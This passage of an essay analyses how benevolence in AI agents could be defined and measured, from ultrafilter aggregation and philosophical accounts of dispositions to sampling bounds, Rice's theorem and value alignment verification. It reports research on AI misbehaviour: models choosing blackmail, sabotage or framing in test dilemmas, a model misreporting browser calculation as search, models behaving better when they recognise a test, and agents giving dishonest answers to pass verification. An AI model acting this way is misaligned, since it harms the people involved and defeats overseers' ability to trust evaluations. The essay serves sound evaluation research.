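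An ultrafilter is free if no single situation forms a winning set by itself. Alexander takes the main theorem from Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann. Under this theorem, every voting rule that meets unanimity and independence corresponds to exactly one ultrafilter, and every ultrafilter corresponds to such a rule. The rule has no dictator exactly when its ultrafilter is free.

Half of the theorem carries over easily to benevolence, since any ultrafilter gives a consistent ranking of agents. The other half, which says that no other rules exist, assumes that voters could cast any combination of votes. Alexander notes that environments' votes constrain one another in complicated ways, so other rules might exist, though he expects them to be hard to find. For benevolence, the constraints would be tighter in a class of environments where human bodies work as they actually do.

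Under a free ultrafilter, an agent's behavior in any finite set of situations has no effect on its rank. No single situation wins by itself, so by the fourth condition the set of all other situations wins. By the third condition, the overlap of finitely many such sets also wins, so a set that leaves out only a million situations still wins. An agent could commit massacres in a million situations, be slightly kinder than a saint in all the others, and rank above the saint. A weighted sum has nearly the opposite fault, because some finite set of situations almost completely determines it.

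The size of a difference doesn't matter either. In Alexander's version, an advantage of 10,000 in reward counts for no more than one of 0.00001. He argues that for every environment there is another that is identical except for the scale of its rewards. This defence is weak for benevolence, because a flood that drowns a village does far more harm than a cold cup of tea, whatever units are used to measure it.

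The rule also never gives an agent of mixed character an intermediate rank. Suppose a nurse acts like a saint if the first number on the ward's display is even, and like a torturer if it is odd. By the fourth condition, either the situations that begin with an even number form a winning set or the rest do. Alexander's theorem about such combined agents then implies that the nurse ranks exactly level with either the saint or the torturer.

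The ultrafilter determines which of the two it is. Free ultrafilters exist, but every proof of this is non-constructive, and logicians have shown that no explicit example is possible. An evaluator can still be sure that an agent ranks higher if it does better in all but finitely many situations, because this holds for every free ultrafilter. If two agents each do better in infinitely many situations, some free ultrafilters rank one higher and some the other. Watching the agents wouldn't help the evaluator decide, because the evaluator can observe only finitely many situations, and those have no effect on the ranking.

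## What the ordinary idea of a benevolent character requires

People call one another benevolent without choosing a prior or a tail size. They often do so after seeing someone in only a few situations, so the word must imply something about situations they haven't seen. Philosophers have mostly studied claims like this through simpler examples, such as a fragile glass. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a person can be benevolent before anyone has needed their help. Fragility and benevolence are both dispositions, which are properties that concern how something would respond in certain circumstances.

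The simplest theory of dispositions is that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives counterexamples in both directions. A glass in thick packing material is fragile but wouldn't break if struck. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break if struck near someone who hates the sound and tears apart any dish that makes it. Similarly, a kind man in handcuffs can't help anyone, and a callous waiter helps everyone while the manager is watching.

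### Responding in a suitable proportion of cases

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, proposed that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. They imagine a sturdy concrete block that breaks only if it lands on one particular corner, at exactly the right angle and with exactly the right force. That one case doesn't make the block fragile, just as surviving one particular kind of fall wouldn't stop a crystal glass from being fragile.

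Agent B resembles the crystal glass, because it acts perfectly in three situations and fails in one. To apply the view to B, an evaluator can choose a pass mark $\tau$ for the situation score and add up the weights $w(\mu)$ of the situations where the agent reaches it:

$$S(\pi)=\sum_{\mu:\;b(\pi,\mu)\geq\tau}w(\mu)$$

The agent counts as benevolent if this share is large enough.

| Pass mark | Weights | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
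|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Equal | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | Simplicity | 100% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 0.7 | Equal | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.7 | Simplicity | 0% | 87.5% | 50% |

If the evaluator sets a pass mark of 0.5 and requires an agent to reach it in at least 80% of situations by weight, A counts as benevolent under both sets of weights, B only under the simplicity weights, and C under neither. With a pass mark of 0.7, A fails in every situation. The 80% requirement gives the same verdicts as a quantile rule that sets aside 20%, so how bad the failures are doesn't affect its verdicts either.

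The view has the advantage of allowing for degrees. The claim that a glass would break in a certain fall is either true or false, but one glass can be more fragile than another. Manley and Wasserman's explanation is that the more fragile glass would break in a larger proportion of cases. Likewise, B is more benevolent than C under the simplicity weights, and equally benevolent under equal weights. The required proportion can also vary with the conversation, since people may expect less of a benevolent landlord than of a benevolent nurse.

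The view leaves open how large a suitable proportion is. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, shows that it can vary widely. A typical fragile object might break in at least 70% of the cases where someone drops it. Fred, a man Manley and Wasserman describe as disposed to become violent in the evening, would do so on about a third of evenings. If fragility means a disposition to break in any circumstances at all, the proportion may be below 1%, because in most possible circumstances a glass is safe in a cupboard or in careful hands. Vetter objects that "suitable" then means very little, as it could refer to almost any share between none and all.

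Benevolence has the same range of possible answers. A benevolent person presumably helps in most cases where somebody needs help and they can give it. But those cases might be a tiny share of all situations, because most of the time nobody nearby needs anything.

### How specific the cases have to be

In the original proposal, a case seemed to be a kind of event, such as a fall of one metre onto a hard floor. Vetter argues that cases have to be much more specific. Suppose a plate has a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of fall. On the standard theory, the claim that the plate would break in a given kind of fall is true only if it breaks in all the possible worlds most like ours where that fall happens. In a few of those worlds, the plate survives. The claim is therefore false for every kind of fall, so the plate counts as breaking in none of the cases, even though it is obviously fragile.

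Vetter avoids this result by making each case a complete possible world, with its whole history, centred on the plate at the time of the fall. The plate either breaks or survives in each case, and it breaks in about 99% of them. Manley and Wasserman had suggested that the plate would *probably* break in a given kind of fall. Vetter replies that their version needs two thresholds, one for the share of cases and one for the probability within each case, while hers needs only the first. If "probably" describes the plate's chance of breaking, their version also seems to describe a different disposition, the disposition to have a high chance of breaking.

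The situations that agents A, B and C face are not fully specific, because their scores average over chance. Suppose that in every situation a nurse has a 99% chance of treating a patient perfectly and a 1% chance of treating them as badly as possible. If the evaluator counts each outcome as a separate situation, the weighted average stays at 0.99, but the minimum falls from 0.99 to 0. With a pass mark of 1, the nurse goes from passing 0% of situations to passing 99%. If Vetter is right that cases must be fully specific, requiring benevolence in every case is unrealistic for any agent whose behaviour involves chance.

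### Proportion or mere possibility

According to a rival view, dispositional words express possibility. This works well for "breakable", since a sturdy block is breakable if it breaks in at least one relevant situation, even if that takes an enormous blow. But such a block isn't fragile. In *Proportional dispositional predicates*, Gasparri (2021) discusses Aimar's solution, which is that an object is fragile if it breaks *easily* in at least one relevant situation.

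The possibility view is attractive because it is simpler. Standard theories of language already explain "can" as a claim about at least one possible world and "must" as a claim about all of them, whereas the proportion view needs something in between that is hard to define. But Gasparri argues that the possibility view faces counterexamples even with adverbs such as "easily", and sketches a hybrid that uses both these adverbs and proportions.

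Benevolence requires much more than acting well in one possible situation. B and C each act perfectly in some situation, and so might a torturer at his daughter's birthday party. One could require instead that the agent be able to help *readily*. But someone who helps readily would presumably still help if they were a little more tired or busy, so this requirement also depends on how the agent acts across a range of situations. Gasparri describes a similar problem with abilities. John doesn't know a laptop's password, but in some possible situation he types it correctly by luck. That isn't enough to say he can unlock the laptop, because people expect someone with that ability to succeed reliably.

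The possibility view is more plausible for some other words about character, such as "dangerous". A person is dangerous if there is a realistic situation where they would readily do serious harm, even if they would harm nobody in most situations. B and C are both dangerous in this sense if their failures involve serious harm and could realistically happen.

### A share of infinitely many cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more basic difficulty for the proportion view. There are infinitely many cases, and there is no obvious way to compare the sizes of infinite sets of them. Suppose a glass breaks whenever it falls from more than one metre, and the relevant falls are from heights of up to two metres. If equal ranges of height count equally, the glass breaks in half of the cases. If equal ranges of impact speed count equally, it breaks in only about 29%, because impact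 speed grows with the square root of the height (ignoring air resistance).

Numbering the situations doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent is kind in every even-numbered situation and cruel in every odd-numbered one. If we count them in order, the share in which the agent is kind approaches one half. If we repeatedly take the next two even-numbered situations and then the next odd-numbered one, the share approaches two thirds, although both orders include the same situations.

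A definite share of cases requires a measure, which is a rule for how much each set of cases counts. A prior over situations is such a measure, so the proportion view depends on the same choice of weights that made B and C swap places in the ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a case's weight is supposed to depend on the context and on how close the case is to the actual world. People who use words like "fragile" would also need a way to know the resulting standard.

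The choice of weights is less of a problem for everyday judgments than for a measure over all computable environments. People who call a glass fragile are thinking roughly of the knocks and falls that happen in a kitchen. Under any sensible weighting of those, a crystal glass will probably break in many more of them than a steel pan. Likewise, friends who agree that a neighbour is benevolent could disagree a good deal about how to weight ordinary situations without changing their verdict. But a measure over all computable environments also includes worlds where screams express joy, and the friends have no shared background for weighting those.

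### Help that doesn't depend on circumstances

Philip Pettit's account, which grew out of work on political freedom, uses no weights. On a common view, someone who chooses one of three options is free only if nobody would have interfered with either of the others, however unlikely the person was to choose them. In *A question for tomorrow*, Pettit (2012) finds the same structure in love, honesty, justice and respect. Each requires some simpler benefit in the actual world and in a range of other possible worlds. For example, an honest person tells the truth when it is convenient and would also have told it if it had been inconvenient.

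The account's main illustration comes from Oscar Wilde's play *The Importance of Being Earnest*. Gwendolen says that she couldn't love a man who wasn't called Ernest. Her fiancé Jack, who has been using that name, is dismayed, because affection that depends on his name isn't love.

Pettit gives no formula for which possible worlds matter. The range may depend on the context, and intuition plays an important part in setting its limits, but probability does not. Gwendolen's reaction to Jack changing his name would matter even if he is very unlikely ever to change it. Closeness to the actual world has a limited role. For freedom, Pettit considers the nearest worlds where the person chooses another option, and worlds where they choose in a somewhat different way. This suggests that the relevant worlds differ from the actual one in whatever matters to the good in question, however improbable the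 difference, and are otherwise much the same.

Pettit set clearer limits in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015). A friend has to visit you in hospital only if you are ill, you would want a visit, and nothing more important stands in the way, such as an emergency in the friend's own family. The requirement also applies only while the friend still has the disposition to be a good friend and can act on it.

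Pettit includes improbable circumstances because people want security against the wills of others. They are satisfied with a vaccine that makes an infection unlikely, but they don't want to depend on another person's whim, even if that person is unlikely to turn against them. Suppose one friend has a 1 in 1,000 chance of forgetting to visit you in hospital, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of staying away because someone offers them money. The second is more likely to turn up, but many people would prefer the first as a friend.

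Judged this way, a benevolent agent must pass in every situation within a restricted range. If situation 4 is in the range, B isn't benevolent, whether that situation has a weight of 1/8 or one in a billion. C fails for the same reason if situation 1 is in the range. A passes if a score of 0.6 represents enough help, which the account doesn't settle.

Under the restrictions, the evaluator also excuses failures that no agent could reliably avoid, such as not guessing the code to a safe. But the evaluator may need a prior to decide which failures to excuse because of ignorance, as with an evidence score.

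For simplicity, Pettit writes as if love guaranteed care throughout the range of circumstances, but he concedes that people can meet only a weaker standard in practice. He also holds that providing a benefit more robustly is better, even if the provider falls short of the full standard. These points allow for degrees of benevolence, but comparing the degrees would again require a way to measure ranges of circumstances.

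### Losing the disposition

The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson objected to the condition in Pettit's test that the agent must still have the disposition. Suppose Ann takes care of Bob but would stop if he got a bad haircut. If the haircut left her disposition intact but stopped her from acting on it, she would fail the test in that situation. If it destroyed her disposition, the situation would fall outside the test's range, and her present care could still count as love. Ann therefore does better on the test if her attachment is more fickle. Ferguson argued that even a gold-digger could pass, if losing the money would end the disposition to care.

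This condition could excuse terrible behaviour in a test of benevolence. Suppose that in situation 4 B gains complete power over everyone, and the power makes it cruel by destroying its benevolent disposition. Situation 4 is then outside the range and B counts as benevolent, which an evaluator would hardly want to accept.

Pettit replied that a gold-digger keeps the disposition to sponge on people even after the money has gone, so the loss of a fortune gives the gold-digger no exemption. In restating the theory, Pettit also said that accepted criteria determine which failures are excusable. Such criteria could excuse someone who turned cruel after a brain injury but not someone who turned cruel after a promotion. Ferguson argued that if moral judgments of this kind separate lovers from gold-diggers, robustness no longer plays any role. That seems too strong, because the judgments only determine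 which situations count, and the verdict still depends on what the agent would do in them. But a range of situations set by moral judgments can't be a neutral fact about possible worlds.

Ferguson preferred to say that being in love means being disposed to perform acts of love in a suitable proportion of the situations that call for them. An act of love is an act of care done for the right reasons, so gold-diggers aren't in love because they act for the wrong ones. On this account, a person can be in love before doing anything for the beloved, whereas Pettit says that giving someone love requires actual care. Ferguson's version seems better on this point for benevolence as a character trait, since a lighthouse keeper who has never met anyone in need can still be benevolent. But it leaves open how large the proportion should be.

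The two philosophers also disagreed about why robustness is valuable. Ferguson said it makes people more likely to receive certain benefits, but doubted that it protects them from another person's will, because a lover can usually give up the loving disposition. Pettit answered that a disposition can increase security without making it absolute. He had wanted only to explain why improbable circumstances matter as much as probable ones. Pettit also said their views converge, because people perform as many acts of love as possible by acting out of love on each occasion.

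The choice between security and probability still affects the aggregation rule. If only the probability of receiving help mattered, an average weighted by realistic probabilities would be enough, and B's failure would hardly count if situation 4 were very rare. On Pettit's account, that failure would still count in full.

In *Consequentialism and Robust Goods*, Andrić (2019) criticises the moral theory that Pettit built on this account. Hurley, in a review of *The Robust Demands of the Good*, explains that Pettit is a consequentialist, who determines the right action by evaluating outcomes impersonally. If love and honesty are among the goods in an outcome, the outcome's value depends partly on what people would have done in other circumstances. Andrić argues that the theory fails because it implies very implausible value judgments.

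For example, two nurses might each bring a polite patient the same soup, but one would have withheld it from a rude patient. On Pettit's theory of value, the other nurse gives the patient a richer good, even if the patient is never rude. One can reject this claim about the soup's value and still agree that only the nurse who would also have served a rude patient is benevolent, so the objection doesn't rule out Pettit's account of character. Pettit has kept the theory of value as well, and still argues in *A Morality Fit for Humans* (Pettit, 2023) that consequentialism can fit ordinary moral psychology if it has a suitable theory of value.

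### Whether one grave failure is enough

Suppose a doctor treats 4,999 patients kindly and poisons one to get an inheritance. The doctor acts well in 99.98% of situations, but hardly anyone would call them benevolent. Another doctor, who is curt with one patient in twenty, acts well in only 95% of situations and might still be called benevolent. No minimum proportion of good conduct gives the expected verdict on both doctors unless some situations are weighted far more heavily than others.

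The proportion view can explain these verdicts if being benevolent involves more than one disposition. Fred is disposed to violence although he is peaceful on most evenings, and someone might likewise be disposed to kill for money even if he would do it in only a tiny proportion of cases. The first doctor would then be disposed both to help people and to kill them. A benevolent person would need to have the first disposition and lack the second. This would not settle what proportion of cases each disposition requires.

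This combination probably fits ordinary usage better than either a single average or a universal demand for help. It allows many small lapses but almost no deliberate, grave harm, at least in circumstances that people can recognise as tests of character. Under this rule, A would be benevolent if 0.6 is good enough. B and C would not be if their failures are deliberate and happen in such circumstances. But the rule rests on intuitions about invented cases, and people may disagree about how much harm a decent record can outweigh.

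One reason Pettit gives for treating harm differently from a failure to help is that intentionally failing to help shows an absence of benevolence, while intentionally harming shows malevolence, which intuitively does more damage even when the victim's immediate loss is about the same. Pettit's book adds that harm is worse when less is needed to bring it about, so breaking a promise to avoid a slight inconvenience is worse than breaking it to avoid serious trouble. By that standard, the verdict on B depends on what happens in situation 4. If B would kill someone only under prolonged torture, some people might still call it benevolent, but nobody would if it killed someone for a parking space. A welfare score based only on the victim's welfare would be the same in both cases.

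## What tests and proofs can establish

The tables so far list every agent's scores in advance. An evaluator of a real agent has to work out the scores, either by watching the agent in some situations or by proving something about how it works. Some measures need far more evidence than others.

A single counterexample refutes a universal claim, whatever the prior. If a nurse must score at least 0.5 in every situation, one score of 0.3 shows that it fails. But no finite number of passed tests can prove the claim for an infinite class of situations. As long as the agent can tell some untested situation apart from the tested ones, a policy exists that behaves perfectly in every test and terribly in that situation. The lowest score in a set of tests is therefore only an upper limit on the lowest score in the class.

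An average needs less. The evaluator can draw situations at random, each with a probability equal to its weight, and average the agent's scores in them. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the $n$ draws are independent, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, at least 95% of the time, the estimate misses the true average by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 draws, the margin is about 0.014. It doesn't depend on the number of situations in the class, so an infinite class is no harder to sample than a small one. (A tail average over the worst 1% of situations needs roughly a hundred times as many draws for similar precision, because only about one draw in a hundred falls in the tail.)

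### How much a clean record shows

Many tests record only whether the agent failed. Suppose it passes $n$ independent tests. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 300 clean tests, the evaluator can put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and after 10,000 below 3 in 10,000. This means that an agent with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such test runs. It does not mean that the rate is below the limit with a probability of 95%, which would also depend on how common bad agents were to begin with.

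A failure that happens once in a million uses has only a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but it would happen about 1,000 times on average in a billion uses. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. The doctor who poisons one patient in 5,000 would be easier to catch, but an inspector would still have to watch about 15,000 treatments to have a 95% chance of seeing a poisoning.

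In the four-situation example, agent B's failure has a weight of 1/8, so 23 random draws are enough for a 95% chance of finding it. For the agent that kills everyone in a single 40-bit environment, finding the failure with the same probability would take more than three trillion draws. Missing that environment hardly matters for the weighted measure. If an agent gets a perfect score in all $n$ tests, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its average is at least $1-3/n$. For the universal test, the same record proves nothing about the situations that the evaluator didn't draw.

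The tests also have to be independent. Ten thousand rewordings of one question may tell the evaluator little more than the question itself.

### Sampling random programs

Random draws seem impossible under simplicity weights, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, a second program could use it to search for a string whose complexity exceeds a million bits and print the first one it found. The second program would need only a few thousand bits, so the string's complexity would be at most a few thousand bits, which is a contradiction.

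Proof has a similar limit. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, describe a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that any formal system can prove such complexities only up to some length. An evaluator who has a 1,000-bit program for a situation knows that the situation's weight is at least $2^{-1000}$, but may be unable to prove that it isn't much larger. A lower bound on how much a failure there lowers the agent's score is therefore easier to prove than an upper bound.

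Legg and Veness avoided the problem in 2011 by sampling programs instead of environments. If coin tosses determine each bit until the program ends, a program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and nobody has to know which program is the shortest for its environment. With $N$ sampled programs $p_1,\dots,p_N$, the estimate is simply the average of the agent's results:

$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

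All the programs that produce an environment now contribute to its weight, though the shortest contributes most. An earlier intelligence test, the C-test, did calculate complexities, but doing so for a single 15-symbol program took more than two trillion program runs.

No general procedure can determine whether a slow program will ever produce an output, so Legg and Veness gave each program 1,000 computing steps per round and discarded those that exceeded the limit. Rewards ran from −100 to 100. They tested the random agent, MC-AIXI (the approximation of AIXI), an agent that chose whichever action had earned the most on average, and three agents that used versions of Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's value for each observation. They ran most of the agents on 10,000 sampled programs. MC-AIXI ranked first in trials of 100,000 rounds but lower in shorter ones, apparently because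 its complex model of the world takes a long time to learn.

These results are averages over programs that answer quickly, not all computable environments. Raising the time limit made no measurable difference, so this restriction was probably harmless. Other choices of environment matter more. Legg and Veness mention a related test from the same period, using environments with three to nine states, in which people did no better than a simple Q-learning program. They suspect that the random patterns suited algorithms better than humans.

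### Tests drawn from actual use

For an AI system that people already use, an evaluator can sample from records of real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI. They took conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After the new model's release, the team ran the same grader on its actual conversations and compared the rates with those from the simulation.

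OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its predicted rates were off by a factor of 1.5 at the median. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and the real software. Overall, the method did no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it did better for most of the rates that changed substantially.

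Such an estimate applies only to the kind of traffic the evaluator sampled. When the team used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A new tool or an event in the news could also change what people ask. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of turning up in a simulation of a million.

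Using real conversations does help with another problem, which is that an agent may recognise a test and behave better because of it. When GPT-5.2 was asked to sort transcripts, it classified at least 98.9% of those from each traditional test as tests, but only about 5% of those from real or simulated use. If an agent behaves well only when it detects a test, its good behaviour on recognisable tests is almost no evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

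### Failures too rare to sample

Several recent methods estimate how often rare failures occur without waiting for them to happen at their natural rate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, began by showing that testing one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. They gave small language models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

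One method estimates the probability of harmful answers by altering the model's internal activity so that it gives them more often, and then correcting for the alteration. If the altered model gives the answer $x$ with probability $q(x)$ and the original gives it with probability $p(x)$, each harmful answer counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a failure. For example, if the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 100,000 times, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, and it generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model.

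The evaluator must be able to alter the model and read its probabilities, and the altered model has to produce the same kinds of harm as the original. If the altered model hardly ever produces one kind, the estimate will usually miss it. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording does not reliably predict the probability for another.

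Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across requests instead. They measure how likely each test request is to produce the bad behaviour, track how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add requests, and extend the trend. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. The method works only if the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution and the trend continues beyond the tested requests. It would fail on the pharmacist who hands out dangerous drugs only in return for a particular forged letter, because other customers' visits give no evidence of the letter's effect.

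A third approach works towards the rare event in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) look for prompts that make a model produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They start with random prompts, keep the ones with the longest answers, search near those for prompts with longer answers, and repeat. If each of four stages keeps a tenth of the prompts, a random prompt has a one in 10,000 chance of producing an answer as long as those that remain. The method needs no access to the model's internals and can work with as few as 200 prompts. But the random prompts are generated mathematically, not written by users, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates of failure in actual use. Different ways of generating the prompts gave quite different probabilities for the same model.

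### Training on the test

The $3/n$ limit assumes that nobody built the agent to pass those particular tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how unreliable the limit can be when that assumption is false. The Anthropic team put the company's AI model, Claude, in fictional dilemmas where it could serve its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, chose one of these harmful actions in 22% of cases on average.

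The team first trained the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, but this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a much wider range of situations. An evaluator who looked only at the original test would have concluded that the problem was almost gone.

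A quite different set of examples showed an AI advising a user who faced an ethical dilemma. Training on these improved the model just as much on the original test with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in the audit. Because the advice examples looked nothing like the test, the improvement on the test was evidence that the model would behave better in other unfamiliar situations.

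Keeping some tests separate from training is therefore very useful, but the separation can weaken. If developers try many versions of an agent and keep the one with the best audit results, they select for success in the audit even if they never train on it. Kutasov and colleagues say that a later model's 0% result on their dilemmas does not guarantee that it is safe in all possible situations.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

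A proof could in principle cover every situation at once. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, limits how far anyone can automate such proofs. By the theorem, if a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI. An example about a nurse illustrates the idea of the proof.

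1. Suppose a checker could decide, for any program, whether it always acts benevolently.
2. Take any program $P$. Build a robot nurse that treats its patients kindly and also runs one step of $P$ each minute. If $P$ ever finishes, the nurse poisons everyone.
3. The nurse always acts benevolently if and only if $P$ never finishes.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this.

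The theorem also covers properties such as having a weighted average above 0.5, since these too depend only on how the agent acts. Sampling is consistent with the theorem because it gives only an estimate, which may be wrong, and has to cut off situations and calculations that run too long.

However, we can still verify some nurses. If $P$ is a simple loop that obviously never ends, the proof that the nurse is safe takes one line. The theorem also doesn't apply to facts about the program's text. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. A hospital could refuse to buy any nurse that runs unknown programs in the background. This rule would exclude some harmless nurses, but the hospital could apply it without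 solving Turing's problem.

### Proofs for particular designs

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build AI systems from parts with proven properties, instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems afterwards. In their simplest design, a judging program filters the AI system's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a default it accepts. As long as the AI system and the judging program always finish running, every final output is one that the judging program accepts.

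The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues regard defining the judge as the main practical difficulty. The guarantee can also fail when the AI system acts repeatedly, because the judge examines one output at a time. For example, ten doses of a drug in a row may be fatal even if each is harmless on its own. A filter that replaces nearly every output with the default behaves much like the idle agent.

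A fixed system with inputs of limited size can in principle be verified by trying every input. But a message of 40 characters, at eight bits each, has about $2\times10^{96}$ possibilities, far too many to check one by one. Cleverer methods use the structure of the system. According to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), researchers have made substantial practical progress in verifying simpler neural networks, but still largely cannot verify transformers, the design behind most language models. For one idealised kind of transformer, the memory needed for verification can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) surveys several results like this and notes that they concern the worst case, so a restricted system may still be easy to verify.

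Any such proof also needs a formal description of the situations. If they are varied enough and the score measures welfare, no agent can be proved to do well in all of them, because for every agent there is a situation that requires a code it cannot guess. If they are limited to worlds with ordinary human bodies, someone has to describe how bodies work precisely enough for a proof.

### A short test of an agent's values

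Sometimes a few questions can prove a claim about every situation in a class. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, wanted something like a driving test that shows whether a robot shares a person's values. They represent the person's values by a reward function $R$ and call a policy $\pi$ $\varepsilon$-value aligned in an environment if

$$V_R^*(s)-V_R^{\pi}(s)\leq\varepsilon\quad\text{for every state } s,$$

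where $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward that the policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, with later rewards counting for less, and $V_R^*(s)$ is the most that any policy could expect. If states count as situations, this is a universal test on a shortfall score. Alignment is exact when $\varepsilon$ is 0.

The test relies on two assumptions. The robot must be rational, meaning that it always takes an action that is best under some reward function of its own. The robot's and the person's reward functions must also be weighted sums of the same known features, such as reaching a goal or touching water. The tester can then ask about the robot's values instead of watching it in every state. In one example, a robot crosses an island where the person assigns 50 points to the goal, −1 to each ordinary square and −50 to each water square. The tester needs to ask only two questions, whether the robot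 prefers going to the goal over visiting more ordinary squares and whether it prefers ordinary squares over water. Any rational robot that answers yes to both will act optimally from every square on the island.

In general, the tester compares each best action $a$ in a state $s$ with each worse action $b$. Let $\Phi_{s,a}$ list how much of each feature the person's best policy can expect if it starts with action $a$. If the robot's own weights $w'$ satisfy

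$$w'\cdot(\Phi_{s,a}-\Phi_{s,b})>0$$

for all these comparisons, then every policy that is best by the robot's values is also best by the person's. Many of the comparisons are redundant, which is why the island needs only two questions.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two test environments can establish $\varepsilon$-alignment across infinitely many environments that have the same states and the same reward function. The tester must be able to construct any test environment, however artificial, and see the robot's whole policy in it, which would be hard for a hospital to do. In a more realistic driving simulation, the tester could only ask which of two drives the robot preferred. The best tests, including one with only six questions, classified every robot correctly when a program simulated the human's preferences. A pilot study with preferences from real people reached 72% accuracy.

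The proof fails without the assumption of rationality. Brown and colleagues note that watching a robot's actions can never establish exact alignment, since it might act differently the next time it reaches the same state. Rationality in their sense also requires the robot to know what its actions do. The nurse with the dogmatic prior would answer every question about its patients' welfare correctly and still give them nothing but aspirin. The proof also requires honest answers. A nurse that wanted to poison its patients could give the same answers as a kind one, so the hospital would need some other way to find out what it really prefers.
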